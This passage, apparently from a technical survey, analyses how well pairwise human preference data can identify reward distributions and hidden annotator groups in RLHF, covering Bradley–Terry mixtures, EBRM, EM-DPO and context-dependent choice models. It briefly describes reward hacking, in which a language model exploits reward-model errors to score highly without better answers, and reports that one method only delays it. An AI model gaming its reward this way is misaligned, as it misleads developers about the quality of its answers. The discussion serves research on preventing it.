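For example, suppose annotators split evenly between responses that differ only in length. If one response is a unit more accurate, 84% prefer it. If it is also either a unit longer or a unit shorter, 69% do. The ratio of the mean reward difference to its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5 while the mean stays the same, so the variance of the difference is four times as large. People's weights on length therefore have three times the variance of their weights on accuracy, even though the average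 weight on length is zero.

In general, varied enough comparisons identify $m$ and $S$ up to the choice of unit, provided $m$ isn't zero and $S$ is nondegenerate. If $m'$ and $S'$ gave the same probabilities as $m$ and $S$, then $(m^\top\delta)^2(\delta^\top S'\delta) = (m'^\top\delta)^2(\delta^\top S\delta)$ for all $\delta$. The two quadratic forms are positive for every nonzero $\delta$, so neither has a linear factor. Therefore $m' = cm$ for some constant $c$, and it follows that $S' = c^2S$.

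This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which lets each response have its own mean and covariances, whereas here all responses share the same few parameters. Comparisons can refute a particular list of features but, as with circular preferences, we can't tell from unlabelled records whether the weights vary between people or from one judgement to the next.

### Spread across people and uncertainty about the reward

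Some reward models produce a distribution to represent *epistemic* uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the true reward due to limited data. *RewardUQ* (2026) assumes the Bradley–Terry model, with one true reward per response, and adds upper and lower confidence bounds. With enough comparisons of the right pairs, these bounds should close in on the true reward differences, but people would still disagree.

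Developers mainly want such distributions to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a language model exploits errors in the reward model to get high scores without giving better answers. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes a model that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response, and subtracts a penalty from the reward when it is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a general formula for a cautious reward,

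$$\tilde r(y) = -\beta\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r(y)/\beta}\big],$$

where the average is over the distribution of rewards for response $y$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the RLHF penalty. They show that several existing ways of combining reward models are limits or approximations of it. For a normal distribution, it equals $\mu - \sigma_y^2/(2\beta)$, with $\sigma_y$ the standard deviation of the reward.

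The formula needs the variance of each response's reward, which pairwise comparisons may not determine. For example, with $\beta = 2$, the independent rewards with means 8, 3 and 0 and standard deviations 8, 6 and 0 give A, B and C cautious rewards of −8, −6 and 0, so C comes first and A last. Rewards with means 2, 1 and 0 and equal variances give the same comparisons, but A then comes first for every $\beta$. The response that the language model learns to give therefore depends here on the assumption about variance.

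### The Energy-Based Reward Model

In *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, Lochab and Zhang build the Energy-Based Reward Model (EBRM) by adding a small network to an existing reward model. The network takes the existing model's internal representation $e$ of a prompt and response, along with a possible reward $r$, and outputs a number $f(e,r)$. The energy is $-f(e,r)$, so the probability density $p(r\mid e)$ is proportional to $\exp(f(e,r))$. This distribution need not be normal.

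Training this network requires examples of rewards, but comparisons contain only choices, so Lochab and Zhang use the existing model's scores as labels. They use the human preferences only to filter the training data, by discarding pairs where the existing model disagrees with the recorded preference. This removes about a quarter of the data.

The network learns to recognise a slightly perturbed label among 768 false ones. The perturbation is normal noise with a variance of 1.225, and the false labels come from a normal distribution around the same score with a variance of 12.25. At inference, the system searches for the lowest-energy reward using up to 50 gradient steps. The search starts from the existing model's score if that lies between −2 and 2, and otherwise from a random point in this range. The result is again one number per response, so the language model's training doesn't use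 the distribution.

The training loss suggests that the learned spread doesn't come from disagreement in the comparisons. The existing model computes its score from $e$, so each $e$ has exactly one score, $r_0$. The best way to pick out the true label is to compare its density with that of the false ones, so the ideal $p(r\mid e)$ is the distribution of the perturbed labels, which is normal with mean $r_0$ and variance 1.225 for every response, however much people disagree about it. Its peak is at $r_0$, so an ideal EBRM would also leave every score unchanged.

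In practice, the fitted variances differ across the categories of RewardBench. On one subset from each, they averaged 3.14 for chat, 1.86 for safety, 1.58 for reasoning and 1.18 for difficult chat. Lochab and Zhang interpret the wide distribution for chat as a sign that preferences there are ambiguous, arguing that the network is trained on similar inputs with different rewards and so learns to predict a wider distribution. A smooth network would plausibly behave this way, but the differing rewards are still scores from the existing model. Comparing the variances with how often annotators disagree about these responses would test the interpretation. The main experiment couldn't provide this comparison because its training preferences came from a larger reward model instead of people.

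EBRM nevertheless improves accuracy, most clearly for weak reward models. The table shows average results on RewardBench and on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Existing reward model | RMB, before and after (%) | RewardBench, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 44M parameters | 42.66 → 45.98 | 55.10 → 56.16 |
| Pythia, 1.3B | 38.77 → 41.12 | 58.18 → 59.13 |
| Pythia, 2.6B | 40.13 → 42.63 | 57.02 → 58.22 |
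| Skywork, 8B | 66.69 → 66.86 | 93.14 → 93.43 |

The largest gain was on harmlessness pairs with the smallest model, where accuracy rose from 52.1% to 58.1%, but that model's accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 81.0% to 78.2%. When Lochab and Zhang used this small model to train a language model, EBRM delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. They measured quality with the same larger reward model that had supplied the training preferences.

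An ideal fit would change nothing, so these gains must come from how EBRM departs from one, such as by smoothing over similar responses, filtering the data or limiting the search. In one of the paper's examples, the smallest model gave a refusal to argue that one gender is superior a score of 7.10 and a speech that complied a score of 10.59. EBRM changed these scores to 6.46 and 0.49. Both original scores were outside the range from −2 to 2, so both searches started from random points. If this model's scores are roughly normal, with the reported mean of 0.62 and standard deviation of 2.31, about 40% of them trigger a random start.

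## Can pairwise comparisons separate groups of people who disagree?

Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, so even unlimited pairwise comparisons could not distinguish them. But B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of a third of people in the second. A chatbot that offered both A and C would give everyone in the first population their favourite, but only two thirds of people in the second.

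The even splits might not come from stable preferences, since every annotator could be choosing at random. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) point out in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that everyone may also consider the responses tied and pick one only because the form requires it. Repeated judgements of the same pair by the same person would distinguish stable disagreement from random choices or ties.

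An uneven split on a single pair is just as ambiguous. But when splits are uneven and annotators compare many linked pairs, the pooled data can contain a good deal of information about hidden groups.

### How pooling changes the pair probabilities

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that when groups with shares $\omega_h$ each have their own Bradley–Terry scores, their pooled comparisons generally don't fit any single Bradley–Terry model.

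For three responses, a mixture with randomly drawn shares and scores passes the odds test with probability zero. The product of odds in the test is an analytic function of the groups' shares and scores, which means that it has a convergent power series around every point. The product isn't always 1, because the earlier mixture of one group with scores 4, 2 and 0 and one indifferent group fails the test. An analytic function that isn't constant can equal 1 only on a set of zero volume. The mixtures that do pass include those whose groups have identical scores, and those made up of two equally large groups with exactly opposite scores.

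When the groups differ only slightly, a Taylor expansion shows what pooling does. Let $\bar d$ be the average score difference between $a$ and $b$ across the population, and $v$ its variance. The pooled probability is about $\sigma(\bar d) + \tfrac{v}{2}\sigma''(\bar d)$. Dividing the second term by $\sigma'(\bar d)$ converts it to log-odds, which gives

$$\log\frac{p(a\succ b)}{p(b\succ a)} \approx \bar d - \frac{v}{2}\tanh\frac{\bar d}{2}.$$

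Disagreement between groups moves the log-odds towards zero, and the shift is larger on pairs where the groups differ more. This uneven shrinkage is the evidence of groups in pairwise data, and it can be small. If half the annotators have a score difference of 0.5 between A and B and half have 1.5, A beats B with probability 0.720, compared with 0.731 if everyone has a difference of 1. Even if we knew the average difference from another source, we would need about 6,600 comparisons of the pair for that gap to reach two standard errors.

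### Counting unknowns

A mixture of $k$ groups over $n$ responses has $n-1$ free scores per group and $k-1$ free shares, or $kn-1$ unknowns in total. Pairwise comparisons provide $n(n-1)/2$ probabilities.

| Responses | Pair probabilities | Unknowns, two groups | Unknowns, three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 14 |
| 6 | 15 | 11 | 17 |
| 7 | 21 | 13 | 20 |

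With four responses, a two-group model has one more unknown than there are pairwise probabilities, so infinitely many mixtures typically fit the same data. With five responses, there is one more probability than unknowns, so the data could refute the model. For $k \geq 2$ groups, there must be at least $2k+1$ responses to have as many probabilities as unknowns.

Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution. A mixture model is *strictly identifiable* if the data determine the shares and scores for every possible mixture, apart from the numbering of the groups. It is *generically identifiable* if the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible shares and scores. In 2022, Xiaomin Zhang and co-authors proved that a mixture of two groups is generically identifiable from all the pairs among five or more responses. Fang and colleagues, who cite this and several other recent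 papers on these mixtures, describe the models as notoriously difficult to analyse.

Two groups are not strictly identifiable from pairs, however many responses there are. Suppose 55% of annotators have scores $s$ and the other 45% have the opposite scores, $-s$. If $d$ is the first group's score difference for some pair, the pooled probability is

$$0.55\,\sigma(d) + 0.45\,\sigma(-d) = 0.45 + 0.10\,\sigma(d) = 0.10\,\sigma(d) + 0.90\cdot\tfrac12.$$

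The last expression describes a population in which 10% have scores $s$ and 90% choose at random. A population divided into two opposed groups therefore produces exactly the same comparisons as one in which most people are indifferent.

Mixtures of exactly opposite groups have zero volume among all mixtures, so this example is consistent with the 2022 proof. But groups with nearly opposite preferences are plausible when people disagree about politics or about whether a chatbot should refuse a request. The data then determine the groups in principle, but a small error in the pair probabilities can greatly change the estimated groups.

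### Rankings of more than two responses

*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) characterises when such mixtures are identifiable from partial rankings. A Plackett–Luce model produces a ranking by applying the Luce model repeatedly, as in DPO-PL, and for pairs it is the Bradley–Terry model.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) state in *MoPLEx*, using a condition adapted from work by Zhao and others, that a mixture of $k$ groups is not identifiable from rankings of $m$ responses if $m \le 2k-1$. Two groups would therefore need rankings of at least four responses, which seems to contradict the proof that pairs are enough.

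The condition concerns strict identifiability, since it implies only that some pair of different mixtures gives the same rankings. For example, suppose there are two groups and three responses, A, B and C. Everyone considers B and C equally good, and the groups differ only in their odds of preferring A to B.

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group (14/19 of people) | Odds of 2 for A | Odds of 1 (indifferent) |
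| Smaller group (5/19 of people) | Odds of 1/2 for A | Odds of 4 for A |
| A ranked first, second, third | 8/19, 6/19, 5/19 | 8/19, 6/19, 5/19 |

B and C are equally likely to take each remaining place, so every complete ranking has the same probability in both populations. But about a quarter of people in the first population dislike A, while nobody in the second does.

The general construction also makes all responses except A equally good, so a group is described by the probabilities of A taking each of the $m$ places in a ranking. If $2k$ groups have different odds for A and $m$ is less than $2k$, their lists of probabilities are linearly dependent. With suitable shares, a mixture of $k$ of the groups then gives the same distribution of rankings as a mixture of the other $k$. Adding more tied responses to the dataset doesn't help distinguish the mixtures if each ranking still contains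 only $m$ responses. But models with exact ties take up zero volume in the parameter space, so this doesn't rule out generic identifiability from rankings of fewer than $2k$ responses.

Li and colleagues also give an example without ties. In one population, half the people rank four responses ABCD and half rank them BADC. In the other, half rank them ABDC and half rank them BACD. For any three of the responses, both populations have the same rankings in the same proportions. Only rankings of all four show whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D.

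They then tested the effect of ranking length by training a small language model on synthetic rankings from two to four groups. When trained on pairs from three or four groups, the model assigned records to groups no better than chance. Longer rankings let it recover the groups.

This test is harder than identifying the mixture, because one comparison gives little information about who made it. If two equal groups have noiseless preferences and agree on half the pairs, even someone who knew both groups' preferences exactly could assign only 75% of records to the right group. For three equal groups with independent, noiseless preferences, the limit is about 58%, compared with 33% for guessing. Short records therefore can't fully explain the poor results for three and four groups, which suggests that training hadn't found the groups.

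### Adding responses that nobody ranked

Li and colleagues propose lengthening short rankings by generating additional responses with the base language model and placing them, unordered, below the responses that annotators ranked. They prove that the mixture is identifiable from the extended rankings if there are at least as many added responses as groups and the added responses have distinct scores in every group.

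However, the theorem allows any response, original or added, to appear near the top. The procedure always puts the added responses at the bottom, and no annotator has judged them. If two populations produce the same original rankings, the procedure gives them the same extended rankings, so it can't help distinguish them. Any additional certainty about the groups comes from the assumption about where the added responses belong.

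The assumption that the added responses are worse than the existing ones is a reasonable approximation. When Li and colleagues scored the added responses with a separate ranking model, more than 81% scored below the existing ones. The method improved clustering accuracy by an average of 43.7% over a single Plackett–Luce model and a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. As with the weak negatives in energy preference alignment, the added responses may improve training without helping to identify anything new about people's preferences.

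### A few responses per prompt

The 2022 proof requires all pairs among at least five responses, but many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt. Adding prompts doesn't make up for this if the scores for one prompt don't constrain the scores for another. Suppose there are $T$ prompts with $n$ responses each, and two groups whose shares are the same for every prompt. Then there are $2T(n-1)+1$ unknowns and $Tn(n-1)/2$ pair probabilities. With two responses per prompt, that is $2T+1$ unknowns and $T$ probabilities. With four, it is $6T+1$ unknowns and $6T$ probabilities, which is one probability too few for any number of prompts.

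With five responses per prompt, pairwise comparisons may identify two sets of scores for each prompt, but unlabelled records don't show which sets from different prompts belong to the same people. If one group is larger, the groups' shares of the population can be used to match the sets across prompts, but if the groups are equal in size, the comparisons provide no way to match them.

A reward network shares information across prompts. The simplest version assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as accuracy and length, with weights $\beta$ that are the same for all prompts. If there are $d$ features, two groups have only $2d+1$ unknowns in total, so every new prompt adds information. Let $\delta$ be the difference in features between two responses. Since $\sigma(t) - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12\tanh(t/2)$, the pooled probability is

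$$p(\delta) = \frac12 + \frac12\sum_h \omega_h \tanh\!\left(\frac{\beta_h^\top\delta}{2}\right).$$

Since $\tanh(-x) = -\tanh(x)$, a group with weights $\beta$ cancels an equally large group with weights $-\beta$. The results of pairwise comparisons therefore depend only on the *net share* of each $\beta$, which is the share of people with weights $\beta$ minus the share with weights $-\beta$.

If there are finitely many groups and the feature differences cover some neighbourhood of zero, pairs also determine every net share. Suppose two mixtures predict the same probabilities. Choose a direction $\delta$ for which $\beta^\top\delta$ is nonzero for every nonzero weight vector $\beta$ and differs in absolute value between any two distinct weight vectors that aren't opposites. Subtracting one mixture's prediction from the other's at $t\delta$ gives $\sum_j c_j\tanh(a_j t) = 0$ for every small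 $t$, where the $a_j$ are different positive numbers and $c_j$ is the difference between the two mixtures' net shares. The power series of $\tanh$ contains every odd power of $t$, so $\sum_j c_j a_j^{r} = 0$ for every odd $r$. For large $r$, the term with the largest $a_j$ dominates, so its $c_j$ must be zero. The same argument then applies to the next largest $a_j$, and so on.

If no two groups are exact opposites and no group is indifferent, the absolute values of the net shares add up to one, so these groups account for the whole population. Unlimited pairs then identify the number of groups, their sizes and their weights, even with two responses per prompt. If tastes vary continuously, there are usually some people on both sides of each pair of opposite tastes, and the comparisons can't identify part of the distribution.

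This result depends heavily on the assumption that each person follows the logistic curve exactly. Suppose two equal groups put weights of 0.5 and 1.5 on a single feature. For responses that differ by 1, 2 and 3 units, the pooled probabilities are 72%, 84% and 90%. A single group with a weight of 0.85 would give 70%, 85% and 93%. A single group with a slightly different noise curve could account for these gaps.

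Real reward networks also learn their features from the data. When each prompt has only two responses, a flexible enough network can fit the data with one score per response, without separate groups. Any groups a developer finds then depend on how the network limits its scores across prompts.

### Do hidden annotator types require choices among three?

Raheja and Pochhi state in their survey of alignment methods that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more responses. They credit this result to "Qin et al.", but it comes from *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024), which appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2026.

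Chidambaram and colleagues use the linear model with known features. They show that pairs can fail with an even mixture of $\beta$ and $-\beta$, where every pair splits evenly whatever $\beta$ is. For choices among three or more options, they restate a theorem by Fox and colleagues (2012). It says that one choice per person identifies the whole distribution of $\beta$, given infinitely many people and the following conditions:

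- The distribution's moments don't grow too fast, which holds for a normal distribution, for example.
- The features of each option vary over an open set that includes zero.
- People's weights are independent of the features they see.

Power series show why a third option helps. If two responses differ in score by $t$, the probability of choosing the higher-scored one is $\sigma(t) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{t}{4} - \tfrac{t^3}{48} + \dots$. After the constant, this contains only odd powers of $t$, so opposite views cancel in the average. If an annotator instead gives three responses scores of $t$, 0 and $-t$, they choose the middle one with probability $1/(1+e^t+e^{-t})$, which is about $\tfrac13 - \tfrac{t^2}{9}$ for small $t$. The squared term has the same sign for people with opposite views, so it does not cancel. If $t = 2$ for half the population and $-2$ for the other half, 12% choose the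 middle response, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent.

The theorem is consistent with the claim that separating two groups requires rankings of four options. Fox and colleagues let the features of the three options vary, so data from many different sets constrain the same weights. In the example with 19ths, by contrast, B and C always tie and A's advantage never changes.

Chidambaram and colleagues prove that pairwise comparisons can fail to separate groups. Under the same linear model, however, pairwise comparisons identify any finite set of groups in which no two are exact opposites and none is indifferent, so the claim that comparisons of three options are necessary is too strong. Chidambaram and colleagues also note that enough varied comparisons from one person identify that person's weights.

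### Finding the groups

EM-DPO, the training method that Chidambaram and colleagues propose, alternates between two steps. It starts with one language model per group and equal group shares $\eta_k$. In the first step, it calculates the probability that annotator $i$ belongs to group $k$:

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k\prod_j P_k(\text{choice } j \text{ of annotator } i)}{\sum_l \eta_l\prod_j P_l(\text{choice } j \text{ of annotator } i)}.$$

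In the second step, it sets each group's share to the average of these probabilities and trains that group's model with the DPO loss, weighting each annotator's records by $\gamma_{ik}$. For choices among three responses, the Luce formula replaces the Bradley–Terry formula.

The first step works much better if the records include who made each comparison. Suppose two groups are equally large, and an annotator makes a choice that has probability 0.8 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. The annotator then belongs to the first group with probability 0.73. After five such choices, the probability is over 0.99.

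Chidambaram and colleagues simulated people with three personalities to compare choices between two options with choices among three. Each person made one choice. The first two personalities had exactly opposite weights, and each made up 30% of the population. For each personality, the table shows how often the best-suited model predicted its choices.

| Training method | First personality (%) | Its opposite (%) | Third personality (%) |
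|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, true group labels | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| Ordinary DPO, one model | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |

The net shares predict this pattern. The two opposed personalities cancel out in the pairs, so the data look as if 60% of people chose at random and 40% had the third personality. For the third personality, training on pairs works about as well as training on choices among three, but for the other two it is barely better than guessing. Training on choices among three helps with the opposed personalities, but accuracy is far below that of models trained with the true labels and more data. The experiment was also designed around the one kind of disagreement that can't be detected from pairs.

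A second experiment used opinion polls to simulate people from four countries. Each person answered 32 questions, so the pairs were grouped by person. EM-DPO was more accurate than ordinary DPO for Britain (71.0% against 68.1%) and Pakistan (76.7% against 75.4%), but slightly less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico.

### Hidden orderings in one language model

A mixture can also describe the choices of a single language model. Chawla and colleagues fitted one to the repeated choices described earlier. Each group in their mixture is a hidden ordering, and they allowed some fraction of the choices in each group to be random. They used a prior distribution that favours a small number of orderings.

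With 50 items there are 1,225 pairs, which give more than enough equations for the 254 unknowns in a model with five orderings (249 free scores and shares, plus five rates of random choice). Chawla and colleagues still acknowledge that the model might not be identifiable, so they tested it on synthetic data with known orderings. The fit recovered up to four orderings well, both at different noise levels and when the orderings were correlated, but it did worse with five.

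The effective number of orderings is the exponential of the entropy of their shares, so two equal groups give 2, and shares of 90% and 10% give 1.4. On the real data, the estimates ranged from 1.00 to 4.89, with 2.57 for human answers to the moral dilemmas. The highest estimates are in the range where recovery was less reliable. One of them, 4.86, was for OLMo 3 7B comparing city populations, where the orderings are more likely to reflect different errors than different values.

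The recovery tests fitted a mixture to data generated from the same kind of mixture. They therefore show that the method can find orderings when they exist, but they don't show that a language model's choices come from several orderings.

### Serving several groups with one model

A developer who can't tell users apart may want a single language model that maximizes average reward across groups. Shirali and colleagues argue for this target because each group's choices determine its rewards only up to a constant, and that constant can change which response has the higher minimum reward across groups. Suppose one group has rewards of 2 for A and 0 for B, and another has 0 for A and 1 for B. Adding 5 to the first group's rewards changes nobody's choices, but B then has the higher minimum. If we add 5 to the second group's rewards instead, A does. They prove that, under mild conditions, the only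 way to combine the groups' rewards for a response without this problem is a weighted sum plus a constant.

EM-DPO's companion method also avoids the problem, though it doesn't use a weighted sum. It minimises the largest *regret* of any group, meaning the reward that group loses compared with a model trained for it alone. Constants added to a group's rewards cancel in this difference.

As the college-admissions example showed, unlabelled pairs don't determine which response has the highest average reward. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, the comparisons even pass the odds test. Three equal groups judge summaries:

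| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium-length summaries have the lowest average reward, but they beat each of the other lengths with probability $\big(\sigma(-3)+2\sigma(1)\big)/3 \approx 0.503$. With uniform sampling, they therefore have the highest Borda count, and DPO ranks them first. Short and long summaries each win half of their comparisons with each other, so the same comparison data could come from a population in which everyone gives medium summaries a reward of 0.013 and the others 0. Medium summaries are best on average in that population, so no method that uses only unlabelled pairs can identify the length with the highest average reward in both. Choices from all three lengths would distinguish the populations, since 22% of people would pick medium in the first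 and 34% in the second.

Shirali and colleagues found a similar conflict in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next vehicle. They estimated a reward for each of the four possible answers, separately for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The Borda count ranked the third answer highest, although it was the second or third choice in every group. The average reward was highest for the fourth answer, "not at all likely".

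They also studied how much labelling would be enough. If each comparison comes with another by the same person, they can approximately correct the DPO objective. If every group labels every pair, some loss leads to the optimal policy with unlimited data. However, they prove that any loss with this guarantee can use only the pairs on which all the groups agree. Their alternative is to train a separate reward model for each group, which takes more resources.

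### What pairs reveal about group sizes

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a different goal, which is for a language model to give each response roughly in proportion to the share of people who like it best. If 51% of people prefer A to B, unpenalised RLHF and Nash learning from human feedback both always choose A, while a proportional policy would choose B about 49% of the time.

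The groups in this method are simpler than those in a mixture, because each consists of the people who share a favourite response, even if they disagree about everything else. Kim and colleagues describe their approach as inferring the feasible distributions of the population from pairwise comparisons, which gives a set of possible distributions rather than a single estimate. They acknowledge that the comparisons don't determine the group sizes, so no method based on pairs can match those sizes exactly.

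For three responses, the earlier limits on a three-way choice also limit the group sizes, because each group's size is the share of people who would choose its favourite from all three. When every pair splits evenly, each group may contain anywhere from none to half of the population. A policy that treats the three responses alike gives each one a third of the time. These shares are exactly proportional to the group sizes if all six rankings are equally common. If half the population ranks the responses ABC and the other half CBA, A and C each get two thirds of their fair share, and B is given a third of the time although it is nobody's favourite.

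Kim and colleagues therefore aim for a weaker guarantee, that every group gets at least some fraction of its fair share. The fraction can depend on the population.

Pairwise comparisons are more informative when most people agree. Suppose A beats both B and C with probability 0.9, and B beats C half the time. Then at most 10% of people can have B as their favourite, and at most 10% can have C, so between 80% and 90% have A. But these limits assume that every person has a fixed ranking and always follows it. If annotators sometimes choose at random, the same 90% could come from a population in which everyone's favourite is A.

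## What other feedback supplies the information that pairs leave out?

If 90% of answers favour A over B, asking each person the same question twice would help show whether each person's preference is fixed or varies from one answer to the next. People with fixed preferences would always repeat their answer, whereas people who pick A with probability 0.9, regardless of their earlier answer, would repeat it only 82% of the time. Developers could also offer more than two responses or record how long each choice took.

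### Choices from sets of different sizes

Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, restrict set-dependent scores so that choices from some sets provide information about choices from others. Each response $b$ on offer shifts the score of response $a$ by an amount $u_{ab}$, and the shifts add up:

$$s_a(S) = \sum_{b\in S,\; b\neq a} u_{ab}.$$

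In this *context-dependent model*, people choose according to the Luce formula with these scores. Adding the same constant to every $u_{ab}$ doesn't change the model's predictions, so the model has $n(n-1)-1$ free parameters for $n$ responses.

The context-dependent model simplifies a fully general model, in which a response's score is the sum of a score for the response alone, an effect for each rival, an effect for each pair of rivals, and so on. Any set-dependent score can be written this way. The Luce model keeps only the response's own score, and the context-dependent model adds the effects of single rivals. For ten responses, the Luce model has 9 free parameters, the context-dependent model has 89, and the general model has 4,097.

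Suppose the model describes a choice between "dog", "cat" and "feline" in which "cat" and "feline" each lower the other's score by $\log 2$, and all other effects are zero. Every pair then splits evenly, just as it would if all the effects were zero. But "dog" gets half of the three-way choices and the other two words get a quarter each, whereas each word would get a third if all the effects were zero.

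Pairs can't distinguish these two cases because the log-odds of $a$ over $b$ in a pair are $u_{ab} - u_{ba}$, which doesn't change when the same amount is added to both numbers. For ten responses, pairs fix 45 differences and leave the other 44 parameters free, so predictions for larger sets can vary widely. In one of the paper's examples, A wins only 11% of its comparisons with either rival but 80% of the three-way choices, which no random utility model allows.

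Choices among three responses provide the missing information. Adding $c$ to the pair $\{a,b\}$ changes the log-odds of $a$ over $b$ by $u_{ac} - u_{bc}$. Together with the differences from pairs, these changes link all the parameters, so pairs and triples determine the whole model up to the shared constant. More generally, Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from all sets of two different sizes identify the model if at least one of the sizes is neither 2 nor $n$.

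This condition is sufficient but not necessary. With three responses, the pairs and the full set supply five numbers, which determine the five parameters, but with ten responses they supply only 54 numbers for 89 parameters. Pairs and triples are enough, even without all 120 triples. Developers can start with two responses and add the others one at a time, collecting triples that contain the new response and two earlier ones until every earlier response has appeared with it. This takes 24 triples in addition to the 45 pairs.

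Choices from sets of a single size $k$ never identify the model. To see why, give each response any number $f_a$ and add $f_a + (k-1)f_b$ to every $u_{ab}$. In a set $S$ of size $k$, every score then rises by $(k-1)\sum_{b\in S} f_b$, so the choices stay the same. In a set of size $m$, response $a$'s score changes by $(m-k)f_a$ plus an amount that all the responses share, so the choices generally do change. (For sizes from 3 to $n-1$, the published proof adds only $f_a$, which would change the choices. It relies on the same step for versions of the model with fewer parameters, so the result is unproven for those versions at these sizes.)

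If only pairs are available, a small penalty on the squares of the parameters makes the fit unique. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that this may be the best one can hope for from pairs alone. But the penalty selects $u_{ab} = \ell_{ab}/2$, where $\ell_{ab}$ is the pair's log-odds, and this can be wrong even when the Luce model is right. If the pairs fit the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted model multiplies the Bradley–Terry score gaps by $k/2$ in a set of $k$ responses. If A scores 1 and two other responses score 0, A's predicted share in a three-way choice is 0.691 instead of 0.576. The fitted model therefore violates IIA, although the data contain no evidence of a violation.

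With choices from sets of several sizes, the context-dependent model also provides a practical test of IIA. In simulations with six options, testing the Luce model against the context-dependent model wrongly rejected IIA less than 5% of the time, as intended. Testing it against the general model wrongly rejected IIA far too often unless the sample was large. The real data came from two surveys of travel choices around San Francisco, with 8,186 choices in total and none between AI responses. On these data, the test against the context-dependent model rejected IIA with a p-value of $10^{-7}$. The context-dependent model also predicted held-out choices better than the Luce model and mixtures of Luce models.

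### Several comparisons by the same person

When annotators each make several comparisons and the records identify them, developers can see which answers tend to come from the same person. In an earlier example, a population split 55% to 45% produced the same pooled pairs as one in which 90% chose at random. If the opposed groups have score differences of 2 and −2 for a pair, people asked about it twice give the same answer 79% of the time in the divided population and 53% of the time in the mostly indifferent one.

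If there are $k$ groups and people answer independently each time, asking each person to compare the same pair $2k-1$ times determines the groups' sizes and their probabilities of choosing A. If group $h$ is a share $\omega_h$ of the population and its members choose A with probability $p_h$, the probability that a person chooses A $j$ times in a row is $\sum_h \omega_h p_h^j$. If two mixtures give the same values for $j = 0, 1, \dots, 2k-1$, subtracting one from the other gives $\sum_i c_i p_i^j = 0$ for these $2k$ values of $j$, where the $p_i$ are the distinct probabilities in the two mixtures and $c_i$ is the difference between the shares they assign to $p_i$. There are at most $2k$ distinct probabilities, so the only solution is that every $c_i$ is zero, and the mixtures are the same.

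Other people can then judge this reference pair $k-1$ times and another pair once. If no two groups have the same preference probability on the reference pair, these people's answers determine each group's probability for the other pair. Two groups therefore require at most three comparisons per person, and three groups require at most five.

Someone who sees the same pair again may remember their answer, which makes a random choice look like a stable preference. Asking about different pairs avoids this problem. If each person has a fixed ranking, the share of people who prefer A to both B and C equals the share who would choose A as the best of the three. Comparisons linked to the same person can then replace a three-way choice, so they also identify correlated normal rewards. This fails if each of a person's answers has its own random noise, as in the earlier Bradley–Terry example, where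 A won both comparisons less often than it won the three-way choice.

Asking a user to judge the same pair repeatedly can also reveal how strong their preference is. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies how many repeats it takes to rank AI models by their average utility across users and tasks. Each sampled user judges one pair of models on one task $d$ times. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and users follow the Bradley–Terry model, with utility differences multiplied by a known constant $\beta$.

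They cite a proof by Gölz and colleagues that one comparison per user isn't enough, even with infinitely many users. Their own theorem shows that the number of repeats for each user and task must grow in proportion to $\log(1/\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between two models' average utilities, and that a number of that order is enough.

The logarithm comes from approximating a curve with a polynomial. Let $p$ be a user's probability of preferring one model to another. With $d$ repeats, the data determine only the averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^d$ across users. A polynomial of degree $d$ in $p$ can approximate the utility difference, $\frac1\beta\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, with an error that shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows. For the lower bound, Aiyer and Shao construct two populations that share the first $d$ averages but rank the models in opposite orders.

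One of their estimators gives a model that wins $W$ of $d$ comparisons a score of $(H_W - H_{d-W})/\beta$, where $H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k$ and $H_0 = 0$. On average, this equals

$$\frac1\beta\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k},$$

which is a power series for the utility difference, cut off after $d$ terms. If the true log-odds are 1 and $\beta = 1$, the average is 0.46 with one comparison, 0.82 with three and 0.99 with ten.

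The estimator can correct the ranking in the earlier example with three groups, where medium-length summaries beat short ones 50.3% of the time although their average reward is 0.33 lower. With one or two comparisons per person, the average estimate still favours medium summaries. With three, the average estimate is −0.004, which has the right sign, but it would take about 500,000 people to put it two standard errors from zero. With ten, it is −0.16, and about 500 people are enough.

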